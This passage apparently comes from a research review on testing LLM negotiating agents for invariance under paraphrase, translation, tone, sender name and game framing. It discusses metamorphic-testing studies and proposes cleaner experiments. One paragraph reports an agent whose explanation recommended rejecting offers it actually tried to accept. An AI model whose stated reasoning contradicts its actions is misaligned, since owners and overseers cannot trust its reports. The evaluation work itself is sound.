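| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 0.086 | 50.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 0.211 | 27.0% |

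The best figure, 79.6 percent, is 121 of 152 cases. Since 152 is 8 times 19, the percentages evidently include the unchanged versions, where only the model's own randomness could have changed the score.

De Zarzà and colleagues conclude from these results that larger models are more fragile, but their figures only partly support this. The smaller Qwen3 model was steadier than the larger one, but in the Hermes and gpt-oss families the larger model had more stable cases. By average change, the larger model did worse in two of the three families. The paper lists ten statistically significant differences between pairs of models, none of them within the same family. It seems safer to say that size was a poor guide to stability.

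Framing a problem as an exam question or a business task made almost no difference for most models, but reordering the facts lowered the average similarity by 0.17 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.27 for gpt-oss-20b. The effect of reordering is more worrying for a negotiator because the order of the terms should not affect an offer's value. The contrastive version lowered the average similarity for every model, by between 0.09 and 0.45.

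The measure has a serious weakness for this purpose. An embedding captures the general meaning of a text, so a solution that ends in "150 kilometres" may score almost the same as one that ends in "120 kilometres". The stability rate also compares each solution with the reference rather than with the solution to the original wording, so two different wrong answers can count as stable if they are equally far from the reference.

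The researchers ran each case only once, at a setting that makes the model choose its words partly at random, so the changes reflect both wording and chance. They also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, may have run out of space before reaching an answer, which could have made their scores low and erratic regardless of the wording.

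### Comparing acts instead of texts

Gupta's ReliabilityBench checks what the agent has done, which avoids the problem of comparing texts. One task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger called Bob. The database contains one flight at 500 and another at 300, and a program checks whether Bob has a confirmed reservation on the cheaper one.

This approach suits bargaining well. "Deal, 95 it is" and "I am happy to accept your offer of 95 euros" have few words in common, but both mean that the bicycle is sold for 95 euros. "I can accept 95 euros" and "I can't accept 95 euros" are nearly identical, yet the second is a refusal. A comparison of texts could easily report a difference in the first pair and miss the one in the second.

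The first kind of error occurs in tests on question answering. *MORTAR* (Guo, Aleti and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the expected answer was "In their home" and the model replied with a full sentence that also named the couple and the county. The reply was correct, but the software reported a fault because the reply's similarity score of 0.56 was below the threshold of 0.6.

A tester can avoid interpreting replies if the agent has to state its decision in a fixed format. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), each negotiation turn consists of two or three sentences of dialogue and a separate action in JSON. Terms that an agent leaves out carry over from the previous offer, so a tester would have to compare the complete offers, not just the fields the agent filled in.

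An agent's action can also contradict its text. In simulated bargaining over a single good, *Who Should Know What?* (2026) records 13 cases in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept an offer that would have lost it money, although it knew its own value or cost. In 11 of them, its written explanation recommended rejecting the offer. A tester who graded the explanations would have counted these 11 as sensible refusals, even though the owner would have been left with a bad deal each time unless a safeguard blocked it.

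A tester who looks only at the outcome can also miss information the agent gives away. If an agent refuses both versions of an offer but mentions in one reply that its minimum is 100 euros, the outcomes match, yet the buyer has learned something he can use. The tester should keep the replies and check them separately for such disclosures.

Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini succeeded in 96.9 percent of runs with the original instructions and 88.1 percent with the most heavily reworded ones. GPT-4o fell from 95.0 to 88.8 percent. The heavier rewording included irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, so it changed more than the wording. However, Gupta reports that the steepest fall came at the lighter level, which only substituted synonyms, changed date formats and reordered constraints.

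Gemini's drop is 14 more failures in 160 runs. Each task accounts for eight of those runs, so new failures on as few as two reworded tasks could explain the whole drop. This is too little evidence to predict how agents would do on other tasks, let alone in bargaining.

### When the paraphrase is at fault

All these tests assume that the reworded version means the same as the original. If the rewording software turns a firm offer into a tentative one, the agent is right to respond differently, and the violation the tester records is a false alarm.

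In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) made the largest attempt to count such errors. They collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier research, built 36 of them into a tool called LLMorph, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and naming the relation between two things in a text. On average, 18 percent of the tests reported a violation.

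The researchers examined more than 900 of these violations by hand and found that 62 percent were genuine. If this share held for all violations, the failure rate would be about 11 percent instead of 18. *LLMORPH* (2026), a shorter paper on the tool, gives false-alarm rates from 0 to 70 percent, depending on the relation and the task. In 15 earlier studies that Cho and colleagues compiled, the rates ranged from 0 to 57 percent.

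The most common cause was a rewrite that changed too much or too little. In one test meant to add a spelling mistake, "What is the capital of Chile?" became "What is the apitpul of Chile?". Guo and colleagues found similar errors in an older tool they tried for comparison. It was meant to replace words with synonyms, but it turned "Who is in charge?" into "World-Health-Organisation is in charge?".

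Repeating the test doesn't remove false alarms caused by a bad rewrite. Cho and colleagues ran about 99,000 failed tests nine more times. In the sample they had checked by hand, 46 percent of these false alarms failed in all ten runs, compared with 21 percent of the genuine faults, because a message that means something else keeps getting a different answer. A noise baseline therefore protects against randomness, but a changed offer will pass it more easily than a real weakness will.

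A false alarm can also lead a developer to repair an agent that isn't broken. In ordinary software, developers can usually trace a failed test to a particular piece of code. With a language model, the cause may lie somewhere in billions of parameters, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains. The developer may respond by adding another instruction, and she can't easily tell that there was no fault to correct.

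### The same sentence later in a conversation

The same words can make different offers depending on the earlier conversation, which a test that sends single messages misses. "I'll give you 5 more" is an offer of 95 euros if the buyer's last offer was 90, and 85 if it was 80. "I'll take it for 95" may or may not include the lock, depending on what the two sides discussed earlier.

MORTAR tests models on whole conversations. Guo and colleagues started from 500 dialogues, with 7,983 questions in total, in which one person asks another a series of questions about a story. They shuffled the questions, removed some, repeated others and combined these changes. They tested GPT-5, GPT-5-nano and six smaller open models.

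After each change, the software checked whether a question still meant the same thing. It first used a language model to rewrite the question so that it made sense on its own. For example, "How old is he?" might become "How old is Alex?" in the original dialogue and "How old is Bob?" in the shuffled one. The software then compared the two rewritten questions and their answers. If they matched, the tested model should have given the same answer as before, and if they didn't, it should have given a different one.

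In this test, 20.7 percent of the checks on GPT-5 and 28.8 percent of those on GPT-5-nano reported a fault. The rate was highest for the smallest version of Qwen2, at 52.6 percent. Guo and colleagues inspected 120 of the reported faults across the eight models and judged 75.8 percent genuine, against 60.8 and 49.2 percent for two older tools that reword single questions. If the 75.8 percent rate holds for GPT-5, about 16 percent of its checks found a genuine fault.

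Many of GPT-5's faults came from not changing its answer when the context changed. When the researchers left out the rule that checks for this, they found 43 percent fewer faults in GPT-5. A bargaining agent would make the same mistake if it still treated "95 for it" as an offer for the bicycle alone after the buyer had also asked for the lock. Invariance tests would miss this mistake because they only flag answers that change.

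MORTAR's changes can't be applied to bargaining as they are. Repeating a question about a story adds no information, but a buyer's repeating an offer of 95 euros three times suggests that he won't go higher. Shuffling his offers is worse, because reversing the sequence 80, 90, 95 makes a buyer who was making concessions appear to withdraw them.

A valid test would keep every price in its place and reword only the sentences around it. The tester would also have to script the agent's earlier replies. Otherwise, a slightly different reply in the second round could lead to a different conversation by the fifth, and the tester would no longer be comparing answers to the same offer.

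### Ways to check a rewrite

Asking a language model whether two messages mean the same thing can fail badly as a check. Guo and colleagues compared their longer procedure with simply asking the same model whether a question kept its meaning in a new context. On 141 questions labelled by people, the simple judge called almost everything equivalent and recognised only 4 percent of the changed meanings, which fits 1 out of 25. The longer procedure recognised 76 percent, or 19 out of 25.

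A similarity score is easy to compute but too coarse to catch a changed price. *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (Akhond and Uddin, 2025) uses one to filter rewritten programming tasks. Its software rejects or retries any version that scores below 0.8 against the original. A rewrite that changed "We will pay 95 euros" to "We will pay 93 euros" would probably pass such a filter, since only one digit differs.

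Preventing the number from changing in the first place is safer. In *TERMS-Bench*, the program sets each price, and a language model then words the offer using a template that requires it to repeat the exact price, leave the action unchanged and add no new information. A tester can use the same kind of template, then run a simple program to check that the message contains "95 euros" and no other number. The template also has fields for politeness, aggressiveness and length, so she has to decide which of these may vary. A template that fixes the exact price can't produce versions such as 9,500 cents or a rebate, so she has to write those by hand.

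Back-translation can reveal lost terms. Software translates the rewritten offer into another language and back, and the tester compares the result with the original offer. If "in cash" has disappeared, she can check whether the rewrite dropped it. A good match is weaker evidence, because the translation may turn a hesitant "would pay" in the rewrite back into the original's firm "will pay" and hide the change.

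Human readers can't check thousands of automatic paraphrases, but they can check a random sample. It is better to do this before testing the agent, because a reader who knows that the agent failed may be too ready to blame the paraphrase. More than one reader should judge each message. When two MORTAR researchers independently judged whether reported faults were genuine, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only about 0.7, where 1 is perfect.

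### The missing test on negotiators

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have paraphrased a fixed offer to a negotiating agent and compared acceptance rates. The closest is an experiment on persuasion between automated agents. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) concludes that rephrasing a request gains an attacker little, and that developers should pay more attention to which model receives the request and how they have trained it. This is some reason to expect that wording matters less than the choice of model. But the experiment concerns persuasive appeals, and a small average gain would not rule out a single wording that works reliably.

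The paraphrase tests also used old models. Cho and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, and Gupta's two are from 2024. The seven in the semantic-invariance study came out in 2025, as did GPT-5, in August. None of the tests included a model from 2026. Newer models may well be more consistent, but GPT-5's results in MORTAR give little reason to assume that the problem has gone away.

Even with current models, the failure rates would not carry over to bargaining, because wording matters more when a decision is close. Most of the tasks had a clear right answer, while an offer near the threshold has an almost even chance of being accepted. For the imaginary bicycle seller, a wording worth 1 euro to the buyer would raise the acceptance rate at 100 euros from 50 to about 61 percent. At 85 euros, it would raise the rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and a tester who tried only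 that price would probably conclude that wording had no effect.

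## The same bargaining games in four languages

Translation is a demanding test of invariance because it changes every word of an offer but should keep the terms the same. It also matters in practice, since a marketplace that serves several countries will probably let buyers write in their own languages.

*The Language Of Bargaining* (2026) compares how four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku) bargained in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi. The researchers ran 4,320 games and kept the rules, payoffs and model settings the same in every language. The players divided a sum of money in one type of game, agreed on a price in another, and swapped resources in the third.

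### Dividing a sum of money

The first is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a pot, here of 100, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If she accepts, they divide the pot as proposed, and if she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should therefore accept any positive amount, but people often turn down low offers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) calls this rational once fairness or self-respect counts towards what they want. So a responder may have a minimum she will accept, much like the bicycle seller's floor, though it comes from a sense of fairness rather than from what the goods are worth to her.

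Players could make counter-offers, and games in the follow-up runs averaged between two and three turns. The acceptance rate is therefore best read as the share of games that ended in agreement, which may have been on a different offer from the first.

Across 360 games in each language, the acceptance rate was 93.1 percent in English, 88.3 percent in Hindi, 86.7 percent in Punjabi and 84.4 percent in Gujarati. The gaps between English and both Gujarati and Punjabi were statistically significant, but the gap between English and Hindi was not after the researchers corrected for comparing six pairs of languages.

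Both players changed language, and the proposers' first offers averaged 43.3 in English and 38.0 in Punjabi. A responder with the same threshold in both languages would therefore have refused more often in Punjabi, so more refusals there would not necessarily mean that the models are harder to please.

Worse offers are a less convincing explanation for Gujarati, where acceptance fell the most even though the average first offer was only 0.1 lower than in English. But similar averages can hide different numbers of low offers. A responder who refuses anything below 30 would accept every offer if all were 43, but only half of them if half were 23 and half were 63, although the average is 43 in both cases.

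### Rewording the instructions

The researchers repeated the ultimatum games with two reworded sets of instructions, using 120 games per language each time. The original instructions were in English whatever language the players bargained in, so they also ran a version with the instructions in the language of the game. The acceptance rates, in percent, were:

| Instructions | English | Hindi | Gujarati | Punjabi |
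|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 88.3 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| First rewording | 93.3 | 87.5 | 78.3 | 70.0 |
| Second rewording | 93.3 | 89.2 | 73.3 | 75.8 |
| In the language of the game | 91.9 | 83.7 | 75.3 | 68.9 |

Acceptance was highest in English with every wording, but the size of the gap varied. The gap between English and Punjabi was 6 points with the original instructions and 23 points with the first rewording. Acceptance in English hardly changed, so a developer who tried several wordings in English alone would have concluded that they made no difference.

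The version with translated instructions is the best evidence that something besides the offers changed. First offers averaged 42.8 in English and 41.1 in Punjabi, a difference small enough to be chance, yet acceptance was 23 points lower in Punjabi. The Punjabi offers did vary more, with a standard deviation of 16.1 against 11.5. By a rough calculation that assumes the offers follow a bell curve, a responder that refuses everything below 26.6 would accept 92 percent of the English offers, matching the actual rate, and about 82 percent of the Punjabi offers. That accounts for 10 of the 23 points. For Gujarati, the same calculation predicts 90 percent acceptance, but the actual figure was 75. The calculation ignores counter-offers, so it isn't conclusive, but worse or more scattered first offers probably don't explain the whole gap.

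The acceptance rates are also hard to reconcile with the payoffs. If a refusal leaves both players with nothing, their average payoffs should add up to 100 times the acceptance rate. With the first rewording in Punjabi, acceptance was 70 percent, but the payoffs added up to 96.7. That means 116 of the 120 games paid out, although only 84 counted as accepted. Perhaps the software left the proposer with the pot when a game ended without a clear yes or no. If so, some of the apparent refusals were unfinished or badly formatted games, and trouble with the format in Punjabi partly explains the lower rates.

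The agents also did not always keep to the assigned language. In the ultimatum games, they used it 97 percent of the time for Gujarati, 95 percent for Punjabi and 92 percent for Hindi. Many current agents would work through an offer before answering, but the instructions forbade private reasoning, so the models tested here did not.

### Agreeing on a price

In the buy-sell game, which is closer to the bicycle sale, language made little difference on average. The players agreed in 97.1 percent of the counted games in English, 98.8 percent in Gujarati, 99.4 percent in Punjabi and 100 percent in Hindi. The seller's advantage, which measures how the two sides split the gain, was about one unit away from its English value in each of the other languages, and none of the differences was significant.

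When agreement is this common, any effect of language is hard to detect. Some games also appear to be missing. If the 4,320 games were split evenly, each language would have 360, but the results cover 350 in English, 325 in Gujarati, 319 in Hindi and 308 in Punjabi. If the missing games broke down before a decision, leaving them out makes agreement look more reliable than it was, especially in Punjabi.

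The average can also hide shifts in particular models. As a seller, GPT-4o had an advantage of 19 to 20 in English but only 13 to 17 in Gujarati. That drop would matter to an owner who sells through GPT-4o. The choice of model mattered more than the language here, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's advantage as a seller in English was below 1.

In the resource game, players traded more in the three Indian languages than in English (about 18.7 units versus 16.1), but their payoffs were similar. According to an early abstract of the study, language could shift outcomes more than a change of model. The version listed for the 2026 ICLR conference reports only a correlation between language and outcomes, which fits the buy-sell results better.

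### Reasoning models in German and Italian

In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) had two copies of the same model play three games with each other in English, German and Italian. Several of the models they tested can reason at length before answering. In one game, the copies divided a set of items that each copy valued differently. In another, they rearranged objects on two grids until the grids matched, and in the third, they chose what to keep on a sinking balloon. The researchers used the same 103 game set-ups in every language and changed only the text around them.

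Each model received a score from 0 to 100 that combined how often it followed the rules with how good the outcome was. With reasoning on, GPT-5 scored 95.2 in English, 94.1 in German and 88.1 in Italian. With reasoning off, it scored 62.5, 57.1 and 63.5. Claude 4's scores with reasoning on stayed within 3 points across the three languages, while the smaller open model GPT-OSS fell from 69.9 in English to 58.8 in Italian. For GPT-5 and Claude 4, reasoning mattered far more than the choice among these languages, but all three have plenty of training text and Gujarati has much less.

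A model may reason in one language and bargain in another. Claude 4 reasoned in the language of the game 84 percent of the time in both German and Italian. For the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the figures were 6 and 3 percent, because they nearly always switched to English. Hakimov and colleagues could not check GPT-5 because its reasoning is not disclosed. The scores give little reason to think that a model that reasons in English will reach the same decision in every language. Qwen-3, which reasoned in English, fell from 78.2 in English to 72.0 in Italian. It may have misread the Italian messages before it began to reason.

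These scores are a poor measure of thresholds. In the competitive version of the item game, a deal scores well if neither player could gain without the other losing, so a model that gave up nearly everything could still score well. The scores would not show whether it had accepted worse terms in German than in English.

### A translation that changes the goal

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20, in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The models played a prisoner's dilemma rather than a bargaining game. Two players choose at the same time between Option A and Option B. Each gets a penalty of 2 if both choose B and 6 if both choose A. If only one chooses A, that player gets no penalty and the other gets 10. Choosing A always gives a player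 a smaller penalty, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both choose B than if both choose A, so choosing B counts as cooperation.

The researchers multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory this should not affect behavior, because the same choices remain best, so it works as a metamorphic relation. But the models' cooperation changed considerably, and the size of the change depended strongly on the language.

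But the Arabic and Chinese instructions contained an inherited error. They described the numbers as penalties and then told the player to maximise its reward. Suppose a selfish model treats the numbers as points to collect. Choosing B would give it 10 points instead of 6 if the other player chooses A, and 2 instead of 0 if the other player chooses B. The model would therefore always choose B, and a tester would record this selfish model as perfectly cooperative.

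Han and colleagues left the error in so their results would stay comparable with earlier work, and they treat the five languages as five different inputs instead of translations of one. Differences between their Arabic and English results therefore can't be attributed to language alone. A bargaining test can go wrong in the same way if a translator renders "the least you would accept" as "the least you would pay".

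### One offer, four languages

*Cash or Comfort* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to testing thresholds, because its offers are fixed. The researchers asked six models to decide for a user whether to accept money in return for an inconvenience. In the main example, the user can delay an appointment by an hour and get a refund. They tried 100 amounts between €0.10 and €1,000, asked five times at each amount, and fitted a curve to find the price at which the model accepts half the time. They repeated this with the prompt in French, Dutch and Chinese, and with several variants of the English prompt, including one in which the user speaks in the first person.

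| Model | English | English, first person | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
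| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

No proposer could lower its offers here, so the differences, most of them large, come from how each model handled the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have turned down €20 for a Dutch-speaking user but usually accepted it for an English-speaking one, even though both users would have waited the same hour.

The first-person column shows how far a change within English can move the price. For Gemini and DeepSeek, the first-person wording moved the price more than any translation did, so their results are weak evidence that language in particular matters. (The first-person version is not a strict paraphrase, because a user who asks for help with a decision has not clearly handed it over.) For Llama, the prices in the English versions are almost identical, and the Chinese price is over a thousand times higher.

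A jump that large looks more like a misunderstanding than a higher price for an hour's wait. The model may have read the Chinese prompt as a question about whether the user would pay, or refused for an unrelated reason. Cedro and colleagues do not say who translated the prompts or how they checked them. Asking the model a few plain questions, such as who receives the money and how long the user has to wait, would help distinguish a misreading from a real difference in price.

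The language of an offer can also suggest where the user lives. Dutch suggests the Netherlands or Belgium, where an hour of someone's time may be worth more than in some other countries. Cedro and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the prices do not follow the cost of living. A tester can rule it out more directly by stating in every version where the user lives.

The models, from 2024 and early 2025, answered "yes" or "no" without reasoning first. The researchers also tried a version that asked for reasoning, but only in English, so it is unknown whether reasoning would have narrowed the gaps between languages.

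### A cleaner experiment

To find out whether a responder's threshold depends on language, the tester should write the offers herself instead of using a proposer. She should send each offer to the same responder in a new conversation and allow no counter-offers. *Sparks of Rationality* uses a format like this to study how emotions affect fairness, with a fixed pot, fixed offers and a one-word reply of ACCEPT or REJECT.

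She might choose offers of 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 out of 100, after a short pilot to make sure that the responder accepts some and refuses others. A professional translates each message into Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi, and a second translator checks it by back-translation. A program then inserts the amounts, with the same digits and currency in every language, so that no translator converts dollars to rupees.

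Even a good translation will differ from the original in some ways. English has one word for "you", while Hindi has three that differ in politeness, so the translator has to add a tone that the original lacks. The tester can have native speakers choose the form they would expect from a stranger in business, then run a second version with another form to see whether the negotiator's answer changes.

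She also needs a paraphrase baseline, as in the bicycle test. For this she can use two English wordings and two independent translations into each of the other languages. If acceptance varies as much between the two Punjabi versions as between Punjabi and English, she has found sensitivity to wording in general.

The tester has to control more than the language of the offer. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study of how language affects the cost of running models, treats the languages of the input, the reasoning and the answer as separate factors, and a bargaining test should do the same. She can first translate only the offer, keeping the instructions in English, and then translate both. She can have the responder answer with a code such as 1 or 2, and swap the codes in half the runs in case the model favours one of them.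 She should record replies that fit neither code separately. In the prisoner's dilemma study, when a reply was unclear, the software asked again up to twice and then recorded the reply as non-cooperative. If a model garbled its replies more often in Arabic, it could therefore seem less cooperative in that language. The researchers limited this distortion by requiring that such cases make up no more than 2 percent of any run.

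It also helps to ask the responder for its threshold directly. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) has a prompt with an explanation of the ultimatum game and a question about the smallest amount the responder would accept. The tester could ask that question in each language and compare the stated thresholds with the decisions. If the model's stated threshold is 30 in both English and Punjabi but it accepts 25 only in English, the threshold matches its decision in Punjabi but not in English. She should leave out the prompt's example, in which the responder accepts 40, since the number may influence the answer.

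The experiment has two versions in each of the four languages and six offers, with 100 runs of each combination, so it needs 4,800 short replies per responder for one arrangement of the instructions. This is only slightly more than the number of whole games in the four-language study. From the replies she can fit an acceptance curve for each version, as in the bicycle test, and express the effect of language as a threshold shift.

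To explain the original result as well, she could replay the offers from the four-language games. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a responder accepts 93 percent of the offers from the English games when it reads them in English, 89 percent of the offers from the Punjabi games when she translates them into English, and 87 percent of those same Punjabi offers when it reads them in Punjabi. Then 4 points of the 6-point gap between the English and Punjabi games come from the proposers' offers, and 2 come from the language in which the responder reads them. She should also translate the English offers into Punjabi, because the responder may react to language only when an offer is low.

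## The same split with a different tone, sender or surrounding game

Translating an offer should not change its terms. It is harder to say how an agent should respond to a buyer's manners, reasons or name, or to earlier rounds of bargaining, because it may sometimes have good reason to consider them. Several experiments have changed one of these things, some while keeping the money fixed. The agents' decisions often changed too, but the experiments don't always show that the agents made a mistake.

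### Rude offers and unexplained ones

Binkyte (2025), in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had one copy of GPT-4 propose how to divide ten tokens and another copy accept or refuse. The proposer offered the responder 5, 4 or 3 tokens. Binkyte instructed it to be either respectful or dismissive, and to give either a clear reason for the split or no adequate one. The responder's instructions described the work as either cooperative or competitive. Binkyte ran each of the 24 combinations five times.

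The responder accepted 36 of the 120 offers. It refused every offer of 3 tokens. For the other offers, the table shows how many out of five it accepted.

| Message | 5 tokens, cooperative | 5 tokens, competitive | 4 tokens, cooperative | 4 tokens, competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful, with a reason | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Respectful, no reason | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismissive, with a reason | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
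| Dismissive, no reason | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The size of the offer mattered most, and tone came second. The responder accepted all 20 respectful offers of an equal split but only 13 of the 20 dismissive ones. If the 40 runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

They probably weren't independent. Binkyte prints the equal offers that the responder refused, and the four refusals of dismissive messages with a reason come from only two messages, each refused in both settings. If both settings used the same ten dismissive messages, the responder refused five of them at least once, compared with none of the ten respectful ones. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, so the pilot is only a reasonable hint that tone matters.

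The evidence on reasons is weaker. For equal splits, a reason made no difference to respectful offers, and the responder accepted 6 of 10 dismissive offers with a reason and 7 of 10 without. One of the refused offers came with the reason that the proposer would handle the "most complex and critical" work, which perhaps made the insult worse. The only evidence that reasons help comes from offers of 4 tokens in the cooperative setting, where the responder accepted 3 of 5 with a reason and 0 of 5 without, a difference that could easily be luck.

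In the cooperative setting, when a reason was given, linear interpolation between the acceptance rates puts the 50% acceptance point at about 3.8 tokens for respectful offers and 4.8 for dismissive ones. By this rough estimate, a dismissive proposer would have to offer about one more token out of ten to be accepted half the time. Each rate comes from only five runs, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

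Binkyte also concludes that tone matters more in cooperative settings, while reasons matter more in competitive ones. The main evidence comes from decision trees, which predict acceptance from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the split and the responder's ratings of the message. In the cooperative setting, the split had a weight of 0.70, the rating for respect 0.30 and the rating for the explanation zero. In the competitive setting, the split had a weight of 0.67, respect zero and the explanation 0.33.

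One can reproduce these weights from the published averages by treating the 12 conditions in each setting as 12 cases and counting a case as accepted if the responder accepted at least three of the five offers. In the cooperative setting, whether the split is equal correctly sorts every case except the respectful, reasoned offer of 4 tokens. The tree can pick out that case by its average respect rating of 5.0, since the next highest among the unequal splits was 4.8, and the whole weight of 0.30 comes from this one case.

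In the competitive setting, the exception is the dismissive, unexplained offer of 5 tokens, which the responder accepted twice. Of the four equal offers, it had the lowest ratings for both respect and explanation, so the tree could have used either rating to separate it from the others. If the responder had accepted this offer one more time, or the cooperative exception one less time, the split alone would have accounted for every answer in that setting. Binkyte's logistic regressions, a second way of estimating the weights, gave explanation more weight than respect in both settings.

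The responder's instructions were to assess the tone and justification of an offer and to decide by "perceived fairness". It had no money threshold, so even a larger version of this experiment would not show that it broke one. The competitive prompt that Binkyte prints also requires each side's gain to be properly justified, and it omits what the responder would get if it refused. A responder that rejected a rude offer of half the tokens was therefore arguably following its instructions.

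To test a money threshold, a tester could tell the responder to collect as many tokens as possible and explain that refusing leaves it with none. She would then write the messages herself, adding a polite or rude sentence to the same offer, and make sure that either all of the messages or none of them belittle the responder's work.

### The last choice in two games

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) kept the money the same and changed the surrounding game. They used their platform, NegotiationArena, to give GPT-4 the same final choice in two versions of the ultimatum game, in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing.

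In the classic version, Player 1 proposes a split of 10 units and Player 2 accepts or refuses. In the three-turn version, Player 1 proposes, Player 2 makes a counter-proposal, and Player 1 accepts or refuses it. The researchers set the final offer to each value from 0 to 10 and ran 20 trials per value.

In both versions, the player who chooses last gets the units it is offered if it accepts and nothing if it refuses. Refusing can't bring a better offer because no turn follows, so a player that wants as much as possible should accept anything above zero. In the three-turn version, Player 2 can therefore ask for 9 of the 10 units and expect Player 1 to accept the remaining one.

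In the classic game, GPT-4 accepted practically every positive amount. In the three-turn game, it accepted smaller amounts less often, even though the choice was the same in money terms.

A taste for equal shares doesn't explain the difference. In a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, a player who gets less than the other subtracts a penalty for the gap. If each unit of the gap costs the player one unit of satisfaction, an offer of x out of 10 that is below half is worth

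x − (10 − 2x) = 3x − 10

This is negative for offers of 3 or less, so such a player would refuse them. But it would refuse them in both games, because the final shares are the same.

A player could treat the two differently if it cared about how the offer came about as well as how much money it would get. In the three-turn game, it began with all the money and made an offer, which the other player rejected. A person might well resent a counter-proposal of 1 unit after that, a reaction economists call reciprocity.

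Bianchi and colleagues suggest another explanation. In the classic game, GPT-4's written reasoning sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name, and many textbooks present that game with the advice to accept any positive amount. The model may have memorized the advice without being able to apply it to an unfamiliar version. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that a threshold an agent keeps to in a famous game will hold in a less familiar one.

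GPT-4 may also have misunderstood when the game ended. The researchers report that all their models had trouble with the rules, such as the rule that accepting an offer ends the game. If GPT-4 believed it would get another turn, it would have been reasonable to refuse 2 units and ask for more. Asking it how many turns were left would have helped settle this.

The result is now mostly of historical interest because it comes from a November 2023 version of GPT-4. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), which tests newer models in negotiations, notes that such early findings go out of date as models improve. The design is still useful because the tester chooses every offer and can add earlier turns without changing the payoffs of the last decision.

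### One email under two names

A sender's name can affect a decision even when the message is identical. In *The Same Email, Signed Differently* (Heierli and de Spindler, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote emails in which a job candidate answers a recruiter and names a salary range. Each model then judged each of its own emails twice in separate runs, once signed with a woman's name and once with a man's. It rated the email's professionalism and warmth and the salary request from 1 to 7, and recommended that the recruiter proceed, proceed with caution or stop.

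Across 1,441 pairs, the average ratings differed by at most 0.024 points between names, but the recommendation changed in 16.3 percent of pairs. The rate was 2.9 percent for Gemini, 21.9 percent for Claude and 24.1 percent for GPT.

Heierli and de Spindler report that the overall rate is statistically significant, but they don't say how often a recommendation changes when a model judges the same email twice under the same name. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of the 16.3 percent comes from the name. By the formula for self-disagreement, 2p(1 − p), a model that picks its less common recommendation 9 percent of the time would contradict itself in about 16 percent of identical pairs.

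The ratings also suggest a lot of noise. In 225 pairs, all three ratings differed by at least 3 points between the two versions, and 224 of these pairs came from GPT. The woman's version scored lower in 126 and higher in 99, a difference that could be due to chance. If each model judged a third of the pairs, GPT changed its recommendation in only about 116 of all the pairs it judged. So in more than 100 pairs, it gave the same recommendation even though all three ratings differed that much. Perhaps GPT sometimes treated 1 as the best score and sometimes 7.

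The experimenters point out that a name may suggest class, ethnicity or age as well as gender. So besides judging each email again under the same name, they could add another female name and another male name.

These were hiring recommendations, and no model accepted or refused a price. The same design would work for the bicycle, with Anna offering 95 euros in one message and Peter offering the same in the other. This would test invariance more strictly than a change of tone, because it is hard to think of a good reason for a seller to care about the buyer's first name. The sender can still matter if the agent knows something about him. If Peter failed to turn up for the last bicycle he agreed to buy, his offer of 95 euros is worth less than Anna's.

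### Warm agents in whole negotiations

The largest body of evidence on tone comes from a competition led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for agents, which then bargained with one another over a chair, a rental contract and a job. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. The first version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations. The 2026 PNAS version covers more than 180,000, according to Walsh's article for MIT's business school, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

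The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each set of instructions for warmth and for dominance from 0 to 100. Agents with warmer instructions reached deals more often and left a better impression on their counterparts. In the rental and job negotiations, where the sides could trade one issue against another, warm agents earned more overall. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less and dominant ones earned more.

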